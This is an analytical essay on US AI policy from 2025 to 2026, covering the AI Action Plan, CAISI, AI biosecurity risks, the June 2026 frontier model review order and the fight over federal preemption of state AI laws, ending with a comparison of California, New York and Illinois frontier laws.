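Lewis praised the plan because it "does not obsess over potential (and often imaginary) AI risks". He compared such fears to the Doomsday Clock, which had symbolically put the world minutes from nuclear annihilation for 78 years. But a disaster can be a serious risk for decades without happening, and governments spent much of those 78 years working to prevent a nuclear war.

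Carol Kuntz, an adjunct fellow in the Strategic Technologies Program, worried about more ordinary failures, the errors that AI systems make. She thought the orders' focus on China was worthwhile but left others to deal with these errors. She argued that universities, companies and agencies should spend part of their technology budgets on experts who can find, measure and reduce them, and that foundations could pay for tools that individuals could use. She considered the task manageable because the kinds of error likely in any one field can be analysed even if the systems are complex. Lewis could accept all of this, since Kuntz asked for no new regulation and did not rely on predictions of catastrophe.

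Allen asked Kratsios about AI risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Kratsios said the government had an important duty to evaluate these risks and had the experts to do it, notably at the Energy Department's laboratories. But he insisted that they must not become "the dominant driving force" of AI policy, as he believed they had under Biden. They were one important point in the plan, alongside some ninety others.

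In August 2025, Allen and Georgia Adamson, a former research associate at the Wadhwani center, described two biological dangers from AI in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Chatbots could give novices the knowledge to make a known pathogen, and specialised "biological design tools" trained on genetic data could eventually help experts create worse pathogens.

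Their evidence for the first danger came from tests by developers and outside researchers. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. In an Anthropic trial of planning and acquiring a biological weapon, one employee who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91 per cent. The company treated a score of 80 per cent as a substantial increase in risk, but the average score was below that. The tests measured knowledge and planning, and neither involved making a pathogen.

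Adamson and Allen found two existing defences weak. The makers of Evo, a design tool, had left harmful viral data out of its training, but users could add the data back afterwards. Companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders against lists of dangerous agents, but the main federal list had only 63 entries, and a newly designed agent would pass because it would not be listed.

They recommended more money for NIST and CAISI, tests of the most powerful design tools, and AI-based screening that would judge a DNA sequence by its likely function. If the system confidently linked a sequence to pandemic-scale harm, the order would be halted and the government alerted. They suggested selecting tools for testing with measures such as a compute threshold, an approach Kratsios had mocked in front of Allen the week before.

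Later evidence supported the warning about lists. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) called list-based screening "increasingly insufficient". It cited research from late 2025 in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that they kept their function with a different genetic sequence. It also reported that people with modest scientific training produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons with help from a frontier model.

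### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Allen told Kratsios that he had heard some people in Washington call the AI Safety Institute the most important agency in the world and others say it should close immediately. The administration kept the institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the plan provided for it to continue.

Kratsios said nobody had been able to define "safety", and that the old institute had tested for diversity-related issues among other risks. The new center would work on how to measure what a model can do, which he considered an unsolved scientific problem. Testing a model for biological danger still meant having a biologist question it by hand. Reliable standards would also help businesses such as banks check that a model was not leaking customers' data.

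The change was smaller than he implied. Adamson and Allen noted that the old institute already chaired a government taskforce on AI and national security, and that the plan kept CAISI as a main contact for testing frontier models. CAISI also gained new work, such as monitoring foreign models. But the administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million, or nearly 30 per cent. Adamson and Allen expected CAISI to escape the worst of the cuts, but still argued that it needed more staff and money to do its extra work.

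### The June 2026 order

The administration soon had to give one of these risks more attention than the plan had. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. The White House then planned a milder order. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump postponed the signing ceremony because he feared the order could weaken America's technological lead. He signed it less than two weeks later, on 2 June.

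Besides the voluntary 30-day review of frontier models, the order set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding software flaws and releasing fixes. Mehta and Williams called the order "a tentative step in the right direction", but argued that the White House was still listening to a few technology executives over a public that wanted regulation. They thought this could damage the administration's goal of AI dominance, because AI companies need people to trust and adopt their products.

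They also questioned who was in charge, because the Treasury led the clearinghouse while the offices with most of the government's cyber expertise only had to be consulted. This is a fair reading of the order. They worried that the White House chief of staff's role put politics above expertise in choosing which models to review. That concern is less fair, because the White House text has the chief of staff consulted on the process as a whole but leaves the decision on each model to the director of the National Security Agency.

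By August the White House had introduced the review. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) ranked it among the administration's most substantial efforts to examine frontier models formally. CAISI has a modest role in it, because the order gives the lead to the Treasury and the security agencies, which need only consult NIST, CAISI's parent body. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked Kratsios and the national cyber director about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. A year earlier, Kratsios had told Allen that he was excited for NIST to "share with the world" how to measure a model.

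## Should federal law override state AI laws?

The June 2026 order left federal review of frontier models voluntary, so the binding rules on those models come from the states. The Trump administration has tried to override such rules since 2025. Aalok Mehta supports preemption in principle but objects to overriding state laws before Congress has passed anything to replace them.

### The attempts of 2025

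The ten-year moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the administration's main tax and spending law, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. Even as Congress debated the moratorium, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which regulates frontier models.

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the AI Action Plan proposed two other ways to limit state AI laws. It directed the White House budget office to work with agencies that award discretionary AI funding, so that they would consider a state's "regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules might make a grant less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's duties. The commission oversees broadcasting, telephone and similar networks, and it was unclear how far its authority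 extended to AI models.

At CSIS that month, Gregory Allen asked Michael Kratsios whether the administration was trying to "max out" its executive powers over state regulation. Kratsios, who helped write the plan, called both measures "pretty niche" and said the executive branch could do less alone than people might think. He said a real solution needed Congress and some bipartisan agreement.

Congress did not pass a law preempting state AI laws. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were promoting new preemption language in November. An attempt to put it in the annual defense bill also failed.

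Trump signed the December 2025 order soon afterwards. It told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws, and Pam Bondi created it on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) lists the grounds the task force may use: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal law already preempts it, or that the attorney general considers it unlawful for some other reason.

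It is harder than it sounds to challenge state AI laws for interfering with interstate commerce. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sales, even though the law affected how farmers in other states raised their pigs.

The order also threatens states that have "onerous" AI laws with the loss of federal money, including grants from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. The law is uncertain here too. Under Supreme Court precedent, Congress must clearly state the conditions on a grant to the states, and the conditions must relate to the grant's purpose. A state could argue that a president cannot use an order to add an AI condition to broadband money.

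Finally, the order calls for federal legislation, but says the administration will not seek to preempt state laws on children's safety, data centers and some other subjects. Mehta took these exemptions, which go further than an earlier leaked draft, as a sign the White House knew how popular such laws were. The exemptions limit only what the administration asks of Congress, so the task force can still sue over state laws on these subjects.

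### Mehta's argument and the replies to it

Mehta published his response the next day. He conceded to the order's supporters that state privacy and data-breach laws already impose heavy compliance costs, especially on small businesses and startups, and that state AI laws were likely to cause similar trouble in the coming years. But he argued that federal rules should come before any override of state laws, or at least at the same time.

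Mehta began with a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted development to go as fast as possible. He inferred that overriding state laws without a federal replacement would deepen distrust of AI and slow its adoption while China was pushing its businesses to adopt it.

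Supporters of preemption can fairly reply that the survey question, as Mehta reports it, concerned "government" and people were not asked to choose between Washington and the states, so some of the 80 percent could be content with a single federal law. The survey is strong evidence against a moratorium with no federal rules, but weak evidence against the kind of preemption Mehta favours, which includes them. His claim that distrust slows adoption is plausible, but he gives no figures for it.

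Mehta's most important claim is that the order responds to a "false urgency". He saw little evidence that state laws were significantly affecting the pace of AI development, while many of them addressed real harms. He also thought people were right to doubt promises of a later federal law, because Congress has worked on comprehensive privacy legislation for more than 20 years without finishing it.

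Supporters of preemption usually reply that complying with different state laws is costly. Kratsios asked the audience at CSIS to imagine a startup that has to comply with one law in California and another in Colorado. He said a technology giant has enough lawyers to do this, but a small company probably does not. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues from experience with other digital technologies that a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* (McGarry 2026) argues that heavy-handed rules in California, Colorado and New York restrain innovators.

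No independent study appears to have measured whether state AI laws slow development, so Mehta's statement about the evidence is accurate. But this does not show that the laws have no effect, and many were too new in December 2025 to have had one. The strength of the cost argument also depends on the law. California's and New York's frontier laws apply their main duties to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so they would place little burden on Kratsios's startup. Colorado's law covers businesses that use AI to choose job candidates or approve mortgages, and some of those are small. But a cost to a mortgage lender does not necessarily delay the training of a frontier model, and the administration's case for urgency rests on the race with China to build such models.

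Mehta also thought the order needlessly antagonised state lawmakers. He quoted Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could act as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". A defender of the order could reply that state AI laws do carry that risk, because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a rule made in Sacramento can change a product that people use in Texas. This is a serious objection to state laws that dictate how a model must behave. It has less force against laws that make a developer publish its safety plans, which people in every state can read.

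Finally, different national laws could burden American companies just as different state laws do, and Mehta argued that the United States cannot credibly ask other countries for a common approach while it has no law of its own. Kratsios had already rejected the EU's single AI law and given the administration's alternative, which is for existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields, with the Food and Drug Administration judging medical diagnostics and transport officials judging cars. This approach is coherent for AI in particular industries, but it leaves open who should set rules for a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use. Allen observed in the same interview that some American companies had agreed to follow the EU's code of practice, which supports Mehta's point because they were adopting a European rule when there was no American one.

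Mehta advised the administration to delay its plans and build a federal bill from what the states had learned and what companies were already doing. He mentioned model cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results, and scaling frameworks, which set out the safeguards a company will add as its models become more capable.

### The order in court

Mehta predicted that the order would attract lawsuits and would probably not have its intended effect. In the best-known case so far, however, a company sued a state and the federal government joined in.

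Colorado's SB24-205 was the only state law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It requires companies that develop or use AI for services such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring to make disclosures and prevent discrimination. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case on 24 April. The Justice Department claimed that the law would force AI models to produce false results. It also objected to the law's exemption for algorithms designed to advance diversity or redress historic discrimination.

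Three days later the court granted a joint request to pause enforcement, about two months before the law was to take effect. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, calls this the first federal action against a state AI law under the December order, but stresses that the pause is not a ruling. Axios asked the Justice Department whether the case was part of the task force's work and got no answer. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decides on a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case continues. xAI was to ask for the injunction only after the state's attorney general finished writing the detailed rules.

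Colorado's politicians acted before the judges ruled. A compromise bill, SB 26-189, removes the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and postpones the law to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Mehta may have underestimated the order, because federal pressure can help weaken a state law even if the government never wins in court. That pressure was not the only cause, though, since Colorado had already postponed the law once, in August 2025, before Trump signed the order. The case also provides little evidence about the frontier laws in California and New York, which do not deal with discrimination in lending or hiring.

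### How state, European and company rules compare

Mehta returned to the subject in 2026 with Laura Caroli, a former senior fellow at the Wadhwani center who now advises the Socialists and Democrats group in the European Parliament. Their CSIS paper, *Toward a Federal Framework*, compares nine texts on frontier AI, provision by provision. Six are state laws or bills: the RAISE Act, California's S.B. 53 and its vetoed predecessor S.B. 1047, and measures from Massachusetts (S. 2630), Michigan (H.B. 4668) and Illinois (S.B. 315). The others are the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a model law that Anthropic proposed. Caroli and Mehta chose Anthropic's text over other companies' because Anthropic wrote it to influence legislators.

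This method shows what the texts require but not whether the requirements work. It also leaves out the hundreds of state bills on other subjects, such as deepfakes or hiring.

Caroli and Mehta found that all nine texts require a developer to write a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted form, assess the dangers of its models and take steps to reduce them. All except Anthropic's also require security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. Most protect whistleblowers, though New York dropped that provision from its final law.

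They attribute the agreement to the small number of people involved. The same few companies lobbied everywhere, and some of the same academics advised both Europe and California. State bills also lost their most disputed provisions as they advanced. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York don't include that requirement. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk, but legislators removed that provision.

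The consensus therefore partly reflects what industry would accept, as Caroli and Mehta acknowledge. They call the shared measures a "minimum common denominator" and cite a rating by the research group SaferAI in which the best company scored 34 percent for its risk management. They also point out that Anthropic chose to withhold its Mythos model from general release, and that no authority could have forced it to.

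The disagreements are about scope, and how a law defines what it covers can matter more than the duties it imposes. If a company with $200 million in annual revenue trained a model using 3 × 10^25 operations and offered it in both Europe and California, only the European rules would apply. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest tier from 10^25 operations, so the company would have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. Caroli and Mehta describe California's S.B. 53 as covering models above 10^26 operations whose developers had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. The company is below both thresholds, and even if its next model took 2 × 10^26 operations, its revenue would still exempt it. European officials can also place a smaller model in the top tier if they consider it dangerous enough, while California dropped a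 weaker version of that power from its bill.

Caroli and Mehta count only three models above California's threshold in Epoch AI's data for May 2026, and about fifteen more above Europe's. Both numbers are probably too low, because Epoch AI cannot estimate the computation behind every leading model.

The laws also differ on which risks developers must consider. American bills focus on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with little human control and, in most cases, loss of control over the AI itself. They set high thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

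In the CSIS report, they advise Congress to build a federal law on the four shared duties. They want incident-reporting deadlines that depend on how serious the harm is, and thresholds that officials can update. They suggest that lawmakers consider a power to designate smaller models individually. They are wary of placing legal duties on outside evaluators, as Illinois has done, because many are independent researchers and the threat of penalties could drive them away.

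Caroli and Mehta argue that a law of this kind would suit the administration's aims, since the Action Plan also calls for better evaluation of models and protection against weapons risks. They are right about the aims. The remaining dispute is over whether to compel companies, because the administration has so far preferred to ask them to cooperate.

### From the National Policy Framework to a bill

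The White House sent Congress its National Policy Framework on 20 March 2026. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* calls it a direct follow-up to the December order and notes that the White House explicitly asks Congress to legislate, which it did not do in the Action Plan. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework* lists seven parts, including child protection, copyright, free speech and, last, the preemption of state AI laws.

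Navin Girishankar and Mehta held an event on the framework ten days later. CSIS's *EST Rapid Roundup* (2026) lists their planned topics, including the tension between federal and state regulation, local worries about data centers, what the framework lacked on competition with China, and whether it could move Congress to act. In a later report, Mehta and Caroli call the framework "lean" and say its goal is a light national law that overrides existing and future state rules.

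A more detailed proposal came from the House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. Their draft of 4 June, the Great American AI Act, combined the three-year preemption with federal duties.

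Caroli and Mehta welcomed the draft's approach. They wrote that it used the same core measures as the state bills and called it "perhaps the clearest sign yet" of agreement on parts of frontier AI governance. It also met Mehta's main condition from December, because it would put the federal rules and the preemption in one law. A safety group, however, said that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

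On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when it releases it.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
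- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must hire a licensed outside body to judge continuously whether its safeguards are adequate.
- The commerce secretary may suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, subject to review by the courts.

The bill is stricter than California's law in several ways. The company in the earlier example, with $200 million in revenue, would have to publish a safety framework for its larger model if it had spent $1 billion on development. The emergency power would also let the government order a company to hold a model back, which would fill the gap that Caroli and Mehta saw in the Mythos case.

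In return, states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers duties already in force. States would keep their laws on children, on their own use of AI and on how businesses use it, so a law like Colorado's would probably survive in large part. State attorneys general could also choose to help enforce the federal rules, which partly answers Mehta's complaint about antagonising the states. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, defended the bill with Kratsios's argument that the country needs to avoid a different set of rules in every state.

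### The position in December 2026

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. The House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer pressed House leaders to act immediately. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick way to pass a law. Senator Maria Cantwell has a separate framework, which Londono says can help consumers and industry only if it preempts state law. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

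The three state laws that the bill targets remain law. The details below come from Caroli and Mehta's CSIS report, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). One passage in the CSIS report gives the start date of California's law as January 2027, but the correct date is January 2026.

| Law | Signed | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit |
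|---|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | September 2025 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | July 2026 | From the start of 2027 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Required every year from 2028 |

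A developer covered by all three laws will therefore have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline for an incident that California and Illinois would let it report after two weeks. A company with $500 million in revenue could manage these differences by following the strictest rule in each column.
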